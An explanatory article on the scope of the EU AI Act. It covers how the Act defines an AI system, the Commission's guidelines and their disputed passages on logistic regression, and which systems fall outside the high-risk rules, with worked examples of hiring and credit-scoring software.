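# What counts as an AI system, and what escapes oversight

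## How can an AI system fall outside oversight?

Governments, large buyers and companies have set many rules for artificial intelligence (AI) through statutes, purchasing conditions, certification schemes and internal approval procedures. The scope of a rule is the set of systems, organizations and uses it applies to. A statute usually defines AI and lists the uses that carry duties, while a company's approval procedure covers the tools that someone has registered. A system that is out of scope or was never registered runs without the testing, record-keeping or human supervision that the rule would have required.

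A system can end up there for quite different reasons. A hospital's rota program may not count as AI at all. A military image classifier certainly counts, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the broadest law of this kind, does not apply to systems that serve only military purposes. A spam filter is AI in an ordinary company, and carries almost no duties because lawmakers thought it close to harmless. And a program that the law plainly covers may run for years in an office whose manager has never heard of it. Behind these cases lie four tests, in this order:

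1. Does the software count as AI under the rule in question?
2. Does the rule reach this organization and this use?
3. Does the system fall in a class that carries real duties?
4. Does the person responsible for those duties know that the system exists?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the rules exclude the system, though whoever wrote them may not have had it in mind. The rules still apply if only the fourth answer is no, but nobody performs the duties they impose because the system goes unseen.

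Excluded systems and unseen systems need different remedies. To bring in an excluded system, someone has to change the rule. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can make some of these changes without a new statute. Under the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the Commission may add a use to the list of high-risk uses if it belongs to an area already on the list and is at least as dangerous as the uses there. Searching harder doesn't help with excluded systems, because an inspector who finds one has found no breach of the rule. Unseen systems do have to be searched for, by questioning suppliers, checking software licences and network traffic, and using contract clauses that oblige vendors to announce new features. Widening the legal definition of AI would not help inspectors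 find unrecorded software.

In practice the fourth test comes first, because nobody can ask whether a program is AI, or high-risk, before noticing it. An organization's count of what the rules exclude is therefore only as good as its search. Some excluded systems do leave a record. A company that sells a system for one of the EU's listed high-risk uses, but concludes that the system is not high-risk, must write down its reasons and register the system, whereas software that fails the first test leaves no such record.

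### Models, systems and uses

A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, such as the text of a CV into a score. A system is the model plus the software and settings around it. In a hiring system, these might include the page where a recruiter uploads CVs, the weight given to experience, and the cut-off score below which applications are hidden. A use case is a job someone gives the system in a particular setting, such as ranking applicants for warehouse work.

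One model can drive many systems, and one system can serve several use cases, which makes AI harder to count. If a company runs a single language model inside three products, and each product does a different job in each of two departments, its AI inventory (the list of the AI it uses) could correctly contain one model, three systems or six use cases.

The Act's *Article 3*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" (a model able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks), but not "model" alone, "use case" or "inventory". It also defines provider and deployer, the two roles that carry most of the duties. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, for money or free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private, non-professional purposes. A software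 firm that sells a hiring tool is a provider, and a supermarket chain that hires with it is a deployer. A bank that builds a hiring tool for its own use is both.

A deployer can take on the provider's duties after the sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text on responsibilities along the supply chain, this happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. An employer that sets up a general writing assistant to score applicants may therefore legally become the provider of a hiring tool.

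### The EU AI Act in outline

The Act sorts AI systems into tiers by risk. The top tier is banned, and the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems come next, with duties that include risk management, data quality, technical documentation and human oversight. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety check under the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring. A third tier carries transparency duties, and the many remaining systems have almost no obligations. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities.

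According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the original bans have applied since February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025 and most other rules since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The delay was partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. In December 2026, a hiring tool can therefore belong to the high-risk class without yet having to meet any of that class's duties.

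### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software firm in California sells a supermarket chain in Lyon a program that reads job applications, scores each one and shows the recruiter a ranked list. What is the result of each of the four tests once the high-risk rules apply?

A trained model that scores CVs is almost certainly an AI system under the EU definition, which depends on whether a system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A filter that a recruiter wrote by hand to reject everyone without a forklift licence might well fall outside the definition, although a rejected applicant would notice no difference.

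The firm's location doesn't exempt it either. The Act applies to providers that place a system on the EU market wherever they are based, to deployers located in the EU, and to foreign providers and deployers whose system's output people use in the EU. The chain is an ordinary employer, so the exclusions for military work, national security and scientific research do not apply. However, if the provider put the system on the market before a cut-off date, the high-risk duties begin only when its design changes significantly.

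On the third test, the wording comes close to describing the product. The passage on employment in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". A system in a listed use can still escape if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a ranking tool much like this one. The Commission classes it as high-risk, even though recruiters can override the list, because the scores are a primary input to their decision. Three other programs handle much the same material about the same people but are classified differently. Software that schedules interviews is exempt, as is software that sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database. A program that helps candidates improve their own CVs is outside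 the listed use because the employer has no part in it.

The last test is knowledge. The chain held a tender, its lawyers read the contract, and the security team reviewed the supplier. Someone in personnel can name the product, and the inventory lists it. The tool therefore passes all four tests and is under oversight, at least in the sense that the people with duties know they have them.

An AI system can also arrive without a purchase. In this version of the example, the chain has used the same personnel software for eight years, for payroll, holiday requests and, more recently, collecting applications. A routine update from the vendor adds a "best match" column to the applications page, and recruiters start sorting by it.

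The first three answers are unchanged. A model still infers scores, the vendor still supplies it in the EU, and its purpose is still to evaluate candidates. Classification depends on the intended purpose and does not require actual use, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidance. The column can therefore be high-risk from the day the vendor ships it, even if no customer has switched it on. The chain becomes a deployer once its recruiters work with the column, because the legal definition of a deployer does not depend on what the deployer knows.

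The fourth answer changes, because the chain held no tender, signed no new contract and did no fresh review. The inventory still lists the software as "payroll and leave", if it lists it at all, and the recruiters may mistake the column for an ordinary sort button. If asked, the personnel director would say in good faith that the chain doesn't use AI in hiring. The two versions are the same for the applicant in 140th place, except that in the second nobody at the chain knows of any duty towards her. The director would have even less to find if a recruiter pasted the CVs into a private chatbot account, which is a case of shadow AI (AI that staff use without their employer's approval).

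### Errors in both directions

Any line of this kind catches some harmless software (over-inclusion) and misses some harmful systems (under-inclusion). In hiring, a rule that covered all software used in recruitment would catch the interview calendar and the automatic email that acknowledges an application. The ranking tool would escape a rule that covered only software that makes the final decision, because a human formally chooses from the list. The Commission's test of material influence lies between the two, but it is vaguer, because how much influence a score has is more open to dispute than whether a program is part of recruitment.

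The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) corrected the AI Act both where it covered too much and where it covered too little. According to the recitals, the old definition of "safety component" risked making the high-risk class broader than the dangers justified. The legislators therefore excluded AI that serves only convenience, service efficiency or performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. They also added a ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Such systems had spread since lawmakers adopted the Act, and the legislators saw an urgent need to prohibit them explicitly. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

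Lawmakers probably hear more about rules that cover harmless programs than about rules that miss harmful ones. A company that has to document a harmless program knows about the requirement, can work out the cost and can complain through a trade association. A person harmed by a system the rule doesn't cover may not know that software was involved. A lack of complaints about missed systems is therefore weak evidence that a rule misses few of them. A broader definition is still not always better, because needless paperwork takes attention away from the systems that deserve it.

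### Who classifies first

In most schemes, the organization that would have to comply is the first to decide whether the rules apply to it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) assign the assessment to the provider, supervised by national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules. Similarly, inside companies, the department that would have to fill in the forms is often the one that reports which of its tools are AI.

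There are decent reasons to let providers classify their own systems. The provider knows how the system works and has to settle its class before selling it, while an authority that examined all software in advance would need an enormous staff and would delay many low-risk products, such as calendar apps. The provider also supplies much of the evidence for the classification, because the EU's central criterion is the system's intended purpose, which is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

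A weakness of letting providers classify their own systems is that they save money by finding them "not high-risk". The Commission has tried to limit this problem. If a provider presents a system as good for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft guidelines treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Forbidding use in hiring in the terms of service does not help a provider whose advertisements show recruiters at work. Authorities can also request the written assessment of any provider that has claimed an exemption. However, these checks work only on systems that somebody has declared or noticed, and the guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

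## How does the EU AI Act decide whether software is an AI system?

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system in one sentence, and recital 12, in the Act's preamble, explains that definition. Hardly anyone doubts that chatbots and face recognition systems are AI, but there are disputes about older and simpler software, such as the scorecards that help banks decide who gets a loan.

### From a list of techniques to a general test

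An annex to the Commission's 2021 proposal listed the techniques that made software AI. The list included machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data, but also general statistical procedures and optimisation methods. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) reports that critics mainly objected that the list would cover many conventional programs. Other scholars worried that a list might leave out techniques not yet invented, and that legislators might not update it fast enough.

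The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, replaced the annex in a compromise draft with two recitals about machine learning and about logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The draft named logistic regression, a common statistical method, as a form of machine learning. The final Act names no individual method. Its definition closely follows that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

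Recital 12 gives the reasons for this choice: legal certainty, agreement with international bodies, and enough flexibility to cope with rapid technical change. The law firm CMS, in *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, points out that flexibility and certainty are in tension. For example, the Council's draft settled whether logistic regression counts as an AI system, but the final text leaves this open.

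The EU also rearranged the OECD's wording. The OECD defines an AI system by its capacity to infer, and adds in a separate sentence that systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness. The EU put both properties in the definition itself, where they look like requirements.

### The seven elements

The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on the definition. The Commission approved a text in February 2025 but had not formally adopted it by April, when the law firm Orrick summarized it in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025). The adopted version, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), dates from 29 July 2025 and divides the definition into seven elements.

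| Element | What it means | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | The system runs on hardware and software, including quantum or biological computers | Almost nothing |
| Varying levels of autonomy | It has some independence from human involvement | Fully manual systems |
| May adapt after deployment | It can learn while in use | Nothing, because this is optional |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Developers encode its goals, or the goals emerge from its data or behaviour | Nothing, because either kind is enough |
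| Infers how to generate outputs | It relies on machine learning, or on reasoning from encoded knowledge | Most conventional software |
| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | The list is open-ended | Very little |
| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Its outputs could affect objects or digital spaces | Very little |

Most elements of the Act's definition do not distinguish AI systems from other software. Villalobos-Quesada (2026), in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, observes that a rule-based spell checker or a tax calculator also runs on a machine, has an objective and produces outputs that influence something.

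The Commission distinguishes a system's building phase from its use phase and accepts that an element of the definition may appear in only one of them. A model that learned from data during development and never changes afterwards can therefore still be an AI system.

A system must have some autonomy to count as an AI system, but a little is enough. It meets this condition even if a person types in every input, provided that it then produces an output that nobody controlled or specified exactly. Villalobos-Quesada asks which software would fail such a test, given that all computers do something automatically. Poretschkin and Naeven argue that the condition is redundant whether autonomy means automation, which conventional software also has, or producing outputs that human-made rules did not fix in advance, which is nearly the same as inference.

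The remaining condition is inference, which the Commission calls indispensable. Engineers usually use the word to mean running a finished model on new data. Its meaning is broader in Recital 12, where it covers both obtaining outputs and deriving models or algorithms from data. The Commission links the phrase "infers how to" to the building phase, so whether software meets this condition depends largely on how it was built.

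Two families of techniques qualify. One is machine learning, as when a spam filter learns from labelled emails or a robot arm learns to grasp objects by trial and error. The other is logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which a program draws conclusions from facts and rules that experts have encoded, as early medical diagnosis programs did with a patient's symptoms. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

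### What the Commission leaves out

The Commission accepts that some software infers in a narrow way and yet may fall outside the definition, because it has little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust its own output. It describes four such groups:

- Systems for improving mathematical optimisation make an established calculation faster or cheaper. A weather service may train a model to approximate turbulence or the physics of clouds, so that its conventional simulation runs more quickly. A satellite operator may use one to predict network traffic and allocate bandwidth. Both systems contain machine learning, but it serves to improve computing performance.
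- Basic data processing follows fixed instructions. Examples are a database query for everyone who bought a product last month, an ordinary spreadsheet, and a dashboard that charts sales by region without recommending what to promote.
- Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding good solutions when exact ones are impractical. The Commission's example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and rates the resulting positions with a formula, without having learned from data.
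- Simple prediction systems estimate little more than an average. They might forecast tomorrow's temperature from last week's mean, or a support team's response time from its past record.

Most of these examples are easy to accept. A sales chart, for instance, doesn't need a compliance file. But providers have trouble applying the Commission's reasoning to software that isn't on the list.

### Three weak points

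Paragraph 42 of the guidelines, on optimisation, is the most disputed. It mentions logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. The method multiplies each fact about a person by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

Here the x's are the facts, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. People choose this formula in advance, and the computer sets the weights and the constant so that the predictions fit past cases as closely as possible.

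The Commission excludes systems that improve, accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Many readers think this excludes regression itself. Villalobos-Quesada thinks the Commission probably meant only software that speeds up computing a regression. That reading fits the weather and satellite examples better, because in both the learned model assists an older method. Poretschkin and Naeven find the passage confusing on any reading. Regression isn't an optimisation method, although fitting a regression involves optimisation, as does fitting almost any machine learning model.

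The Commission's reason is no clearer. The Commission writes that these models have the capacity to infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, but under Recital 12 the capacity to infer is what takes a system beyond basic data processing.

The same paragraph suggests that many years of established use could be a sign that a system is mere data processing, but age is a poor guide. Spam filters trained on labelled emails are not new, and the Commission itself cites them as AI. There may be a case for regulating old methods more lightly because supervisors understand how they fail, but that doesn't affect whether a method infers.

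In paragraph 49, on simple prediction, the Commission excludes every system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if it technically uses machine learning. The test therefore concerns how well a system performs, not its technique. Villalobos-Quesada notes that the Commission sets no threshold. Read literally, the paragraph would exempt a large neural network that predicts no better than an average, which would reward bad models. The examples suggest that the Commission meant to exempt only the crude baselines that analysts use for comparison, and this is probably the safer reading.

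The third problem is how to classify programs that follow rules written by people. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), a guide that predates the Commission's text, gives the example of a program that decides asylum cases by applying such rules. The guide places it outside the Act because it does not infer how to decide. But the Commission counts expert systems as AI, and they also apply rules that people have encoded. The Commission names early medical diagnosis programs as a prominent example of AI, then refers a few pages later to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". It also lists search methods among the AI techniques, although the excluded chess program works almost entirely by searching.

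One way to reconcile these passages is to ask whether the program reasons or only executes instructions. An expert system with an inference engine reasons, because it combines general rules to reach a conclusion that nobody wrote down for that case. A program that checks three conditions in a fixed order and prints "refused" only executes instructions. The distinction makes sense at these extremes, but in between, a programmer could often write the same rules in either form and get the same answers.

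### Three ways to score a borrower

Suppose three lenders score consumer loan applicants and mostly reach the same results. The first uses a table of points that its credit manager set from experience. The second fits a logistic regression to its past loans. The third uses boosted trees, a machine learning method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

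Different methods can realistically produce similar results. Poretschkin and Naeven used logistic regression to build two scorecards from public data on 150,000 borrowers. They built one by grouping incomes and other facts into bands by hand, guided by statistics, and keeping every fact that passed a set threshold. Algorithms chose both the bands and the facts for the other. They then tested how well each card ranked borrowers whose data had not been used to build it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The manual card scored 0.8502 and the more automated one 0.8517.

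An applicant with a monthly income of 4,000 who has once paid a bill 30 to 59 days late loses 16 points for these two facts on either card. The manual card deducts 14 points for the late payment and 2 for the income, while the more automated card deducts 13 and 3. A credit manager with no data might have chosen the same numbers. Since 20 points double the odds of avoiding default, losing 16 multiplies those odds by 2^(−16/20), or about 0.57.

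Poretschkin and Naeven grade such systems by how far data determine the way they turn input into output. At level 0, people specify everything. At level 1, data determine the numbers in a formula that people chose. At level 2, data also determine which options are used from a list that people wrote, such as which facts to include. At level 3, the structure itself is derived from data, as in a decision tree. At level 4, which includes neural networks, data also determine how the system represents its input. A system takes the level of its highest-ranking component.

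| Scorer | What data determine | Level | AI system under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points table set from experience | Nothing | 0 | No |
| Logistic regression with bands and facts chosen by people | The weights | 1 | Disputed |
| Logistic regression with bands and facts chosen by algorithms | The weights, the facts and the bands | 3 | Very probably |
| Boosted trees | The structure and the numbers in it | 3 | Yes |

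The two regression cards end up in different rows because of how their bands arose. In the more automated version, an algorithm tries out cut-off points for each fact and keeps the one with the largest information gain:

gain = H(all) − [share₁ × H(group 1) + share₂ × H(group 2)]

H is the entropy of a group. It measures how mixed the group is, and is zero if everyone in it repaid or everyone defaulted. The algorithm then splits the resulting groups again until it reaches a limit that people have set. Nobody wrote the final bands in advance, so Poretschkin and Naeven count them as a structure built from the data.

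Human intervention can undo this. If an analyst merges two similar income bands, the card stays at level 3. If the analyst discards the algorithm's bands and draws new ones, that part of the card loses its capability to infer, according to Poretschkin and Naeven's analysis. A scorecard's legal status can therefore depend on a development decision that an inspector could not detect from the finished table of points. She would need the development records, but a lender that believes its scorecard is not AI has no duty under the Act to keep them.

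Whether the ordinary regression at level 1 counts as AI depends on how one reads paragraph 42. If the Commission meant to exclude regression, the card is outside the Act. If it did not, the card is AI, because fitting the weights to past loans already derives a model from data. The second reading seems to fit the Act better. Recital 12 refers to deriving models from data without requiring that the formula also come from the data, and the guidelines cannot override the Act. The Act's purpose also offers some support for this reading. The legislators listed credit scoring as a high-risk use, and regression is a standard way to do it, so excluding regression would leave out a good part of the activity they listed. This argument is suggestive at most, since the entry would still cover newer models.

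The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk systems do not settle which software counts as an AI system. Their passage on credit scoring focuses on the intended purpose and names no technique. One example of a high-risk system is "an AI system" that turns a person's payment behaviour and income into a number that supports a decision on a consumer loan or a mortgage. All three lenders' scorers do this, but the example covers them only if they are already AI systems. Where a bank has linked models for lending and for calculating its capital reserves, the draft refers providers and authorities back to Article 3(1) to determine whether the models form one system or two.

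### Too broad, too narrow or inconsistent

The credit industry mostly complains that the definition is too broad. During the Commission's consultation, industry representatives repeatedly doubted that logistic regression should count as AI. Medical researchers faced a similar difficulty when Villalobos-Quesada applied the seven elements to SPIDeRR, a tool not yet in use that estimates the probability of rheumatic diseases from a questionnaire. Researchers chose the questions, a logistic regression set the weights, and a person could calculate the finished formula by hand. The tool inferred its weights during development but infers little or nothing in use, and it matches none of the Commission's excluded examples. Villalobos-Quesada could not reach a firm conclusion about whether it is an AI system.

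She expects these doubts to make organisations overcautious, and has seen this happen in her own research group. A Dutch non-governmental organisation advises people to "err on the side of caution". Researchers may then spend time documenting simple statistics as if they were AI.

The Commission's partial answer is that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act. A shop that wrongly counts its sales forecasting software as AI loses very little. The answer is weaker for medicine and lending, where software that counts as AI can face the full set of high-risk duties.

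Critics can also argue that the definition is too narrow. The applicant who loses 16 points is no better off because a credit manager made up the numbers, and a hand-set table may well be less accurate than a fitted one. Defenders of the Act can reply that it was never meant to cover all harmful software, and that recital 12 deliberately distinguishes AI from simpler programs. Other laws can also apply. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, a commentary on a pending case, cites the 2023 SCHUFA judgment, in which the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score automatically is an automated decision under data protection law if the lender draws strongly on the score. Because that rule depends on automation, it could also apply to a points table, but it does not require the testing and documentation that the AI Act does.

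The charge of inconsistency is the hardest to answer. Specialists disagree about whether logistic regression, one of the best-known methods in statistics, counts as an AI system under the Commission's guidelines, so the guidelines have not given them the legal certainty intended in recital 12. The Commission says that each system needs its own assessment because the definition should not be applied mechanically and no exhaustive list is possible. That is reasonable for new kinds of software, but harder to justify for a method this well known.

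### Waiting for a court

The Court of Justice, whose interpretation of the Act is final, has apparently not yet ruled on Article 3(1). The closest pending case, C-245/25, began as a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers. The evidence includes a report by an expert who used software that, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026), simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The Sofia District Court asks whether the term "high-risk AI system" includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence".

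The question treats automation and AI as interchangeable, but the definition does not. A simulator that applies fixed equations of motion might not be AI, so the Court would have good reason to start with the definition in Article 3(1). It could also avoid the issue, because the relevant high-risk category covers systems that assist a judicial authority, and EU Law Radar points out that, on a literal reading, a court's expert is not a judicial authority.

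Other cases are less promising. In C-806/24, the same Bulgarian court asks whether a customer may learn how an algorithm calculated a phone bill. None of its 17 questions concerns Article 3(1), although software that applies a tariff to recorded usage looks much like basic data processing (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025). In December 2025, the Court rejected a later reference between the same parties as manifestly inadmissible because the Bulgarian court had supplied too little information (*Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, notes that both C-806/24 and C-245/25 rely on Article 86, the Act's right to an explanation, and argues that neither can succeed on that basis yet.

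A Polish reference, C-159/25, concerns software that assigns cases to judges at random. CADE Project's *Court of Justice of the EU faces landmark question* places the software among the judicial AI tools that the Act treats as high-risk. That label is doubtful, because a random draw involves no inference. But part of the challenge quoted by EU Law Radar is that outsiders cannot see the source code, and without it or other technical records, they cannot apply the Act's definition of an AI system with much confidence.

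The Commission could clarify paragraph 42 without waiting for a judgment. *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* describes the guidelines as "designed to evolve over time", but there is no sign yet of a revised version. The Commission's overview page on the Act, updated to include the ninth ban, still links to the guidelines on the definition. A footnote in the July 2025 text still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for systems already on the market, a date set before the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. Some member states, including the Netherlands, have published their own guidance. Villalobos-Quesada warns that national authorities may interpret the definition differently, in which case a lender's scorecard could count as an AI system in one country but not in another.

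## Which AI systems escape the EU's high-risk rules?

Few of the AI Act's requirements apply to software that counts as AI under Article 3(1) unless Article 6 classifies it as high-risk. The high-risk class covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates and AI for the uses listed in Annex III. A system on the Annex III list still avoids most of the Act's requirements if it qualifies for an exemption in Article 6(3), known as the filter.

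The most detailed guidance on these lines is a draft that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission took comments until 23 July and plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It had apparently not done so by early December. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's summary, warns that the draft may classify more AI in products as high-risk than businesses had assumed, and that the filter could be narrower than many providers expect.

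### AI in regulated products

Annex I lists laws covering products such as toys, lifts, medical devices, radio equipment, cars and aircraft. An AI system is high-risk by this route only if it is a safety component of a product covered by these laws, or is itself such a product. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, the official text of the rule, these conditions apply whether the AI reaches the market with the product or separately, so a software update can be a high-risk system too.

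A component can be a safety component because of its purpose or because of what happens when it fails. The provider has a lot of control over the first test, since it states the purpose in its own instructions and sales material. It has less control over the second, for which the European Commission looks at the system's architecture and the ways it can go wrong. The Commission's examples include the following:

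| AI system | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent injury |
| Lift software that times the doors for efficiency | Probably | A malfunction could injure someone |
| Software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently | Depends on the appliance's design | A failure might cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion |
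| Thermostat that learns a household's routine | Usually not | A failure means discomfort or a higher bill |
| Music recommendations in a connected toy | No | A bad recommendation endangers nobody |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, which excludes convenience and efficiency software. The change may be modest in practice. The regulation kept the failure test, so the gas software in the table is still a safety component if a fault could poison someone, whatever purpose the provider states. The Commission's draft, written before the amendment took effect, already excluded much the same software.

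The definition in the new text still mentions danger to property, but the clause that preserves the failure test for convenience and efficiency software mentions only health and safety. Optimisation software whose failure could burst a pipe without hurting anyone may therefore escape the high-risk rules.

According to the Commission, a product can meet the condition about outside assessment even if its manufacturer checks it without an outside body. Some product laws allow this if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that create a presumption of compliance. A toy maker that takes this option still has a high-risk system, because the choice of procedure doesn't change the product's risk. The amendment confirms that such a manufacturer need not hire an outside body just because the product contains high-risk AI, but the standards it follows must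 then also cover the AI Act's requirements.

Manufacturers escape the high-risk rules if the product law lets them assess safety themselves without conditions, and household gadgets may benefit most. The law on radio equipment allows such self-assessment for ordinary safety. It can require an outside assessment for other matters, such as use of the radio spectrum, but under the amendment an assessment needed only for those matters no longer makes a product high-risk. If a wireless door lock could trap a family in a fire, its software would be a safety component, but the lock would seem to fail the second condition for high-risk status unless another product law covers it.

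Most of the Act no longer applies to machinery, because legislators moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B to avoid overlapping rules. The high-risk duties apply directly only to products under Section A. For Section B products, which include cars and aircraft, the original Act applied little beyond the classification rule and left the duties to each sector's own law, as the text archived by AGORA shows. The camera system that protects workers from a robot is still high-risk, but its AI duties will come from the Machinery Regulation once the Commission adds them.

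The Commission must bring those duties into force by 2 August 2028, with protection consistent with the AI Act. If it is late, the camera system could be classed as high-risk for a while before those duties apply, although the ordinary machine safety rules would still cover it. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify which AI Act duties it will limit for Section A products whose own laws already protect people equally well.

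### Uses on the Annex III list

The second route covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the uses listed within each area count, and here classification depends on the intended purpose alone. The list is worded narrowly, so it excludes some systems that are very similar to the ones it covers.

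The high-risk entry for credit, for example, covers the scoring of natural persons, so a system that scores companies from their balance sheets is not high-risk. The European Commission extends this exemption to the scoring of an owner who personally backs a company loan, because it considers the company the main beneficiary. The same owner would be covered when applying for a mortgage, although the lender might look at much the same facts.

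An accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering is fulfilling its own legal duty, so the Commission does not regard it as acting on behalf of the police, and its system falls outside the law enforcement entry. Matching a traveller's face to her passport photo is verification, which the high-risk list excludes. If the border gate also compares her face with a criminal database, the system identifies people and is high-risk. A system that follows someone by a red scarf or a number plate uses no biometric data, so the biometrics entry does not cover it.

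A disclaimer alone does not take a system off the high-risk list, because the European Commission expects all of the provider's material to state the same limits. This matters most for general-purpose assistants, which can rank job applicants even if no one sells them for that purpose.

However, a clear and consistent exclusion has legal value. When an employer becomes a provider by turning an ordinary assistant into a hiring tool, the amended Article 25 requires the original provider to help with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. This obligation does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer then has a provider's duties without the right to the documents it needs to perform them.

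### The four conditions of the filter

Some systems on the Annex III list do too little to justify heavy regulation, so Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system meets at least one of four conditions. This exemption does not apply to AI on the product route.

| Condition | Meets it | Goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" |
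| (b) Improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| (c) Detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones, for quality control | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| (d) Prepares for an assessment | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision in the case |

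Condition (c) allows the software the largest role, because its findings may lead someone to reopen a finished decision. The software can't overwrite the decision on its own. Whoever reopens it must properly review the original evidence as well as the discrepancy.

If a system meets any one of the four conditions, its provider doesn't need to prove separately that it is harmless, and the Commission accepts that some risk may remain. But the Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly, guided by the principle that an exempt system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. In harder cases, this principle probably matters more than the wording of any one condition.

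A system that profiles people cannot use the filter. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. Predicting who will miss shifts is profiling, but grouping people by age or height may not be.

The people profiled need not be the ones the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, software checks whether hiring decisions depart from a company's usual pattern. This could satisfy condition (c), but the software is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters who conduct the interviews. A similar audit that uses only anonymised records of past decisions is exempt.

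### Sorting CVs and ranking people

Suppose the Californian firm from the earlier example sells two versions of its hiring program to the supermarket chain. The basic version copies degrees and past jobs from each CV into standard fields and files the application under the right vacancy. The full version also scores every applicant against the job description.

Both versions are on the Annex III list because they process job applications for recruitment. The basic version qualifies for the filter because it reorganises information without judging it, and it does no profiling, since it doesn't evaluate anyone. The Commission's draft describes a similar tool as performing a narrow procedural task, but cites condition (d), which covers preparatory tasks. The error hardly matters here, since either condition would be enough. The firm has to document and register its conclusion, and then neither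 the firm nor the chain has any high-risk duties for the program.

The full version is high-risk because recruiters would rely on its scores. Scoring individuals on their skills and work history is also profiling, so the firm could not use the filter even if the system met one of its conditions.

Adding a search function makes the basic version harder to classify. A searchable CV database is exempt, but one of the Commission's high-risk examples is software that searches CV databases and websites using criteria recruiters enter, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist. The basic version would presumably stay exempt if it listed every CV that mentions a forklift licence in alphabetical order, but if it showed the 20 best matches first, it would be ranking people. Search tools often sort results by relevance, so a provider could start ranking people through a change that its engineers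 consider cosmetic.

The Commission similarly exempts software that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a readable job description. If the software chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because it influences who has a chance of getting the job.

### Human reviewers, split systems and agents

Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's class under the AI Act, because the class depends on the system's purpose. Some other laws do depend on who makes the final decision. The Commission treats human oversight as one of the duties that come with high-risk status. What people do can still serve as evidence that the filter applies, for instance if it shows that someone had finished an assessment before the software checked it.

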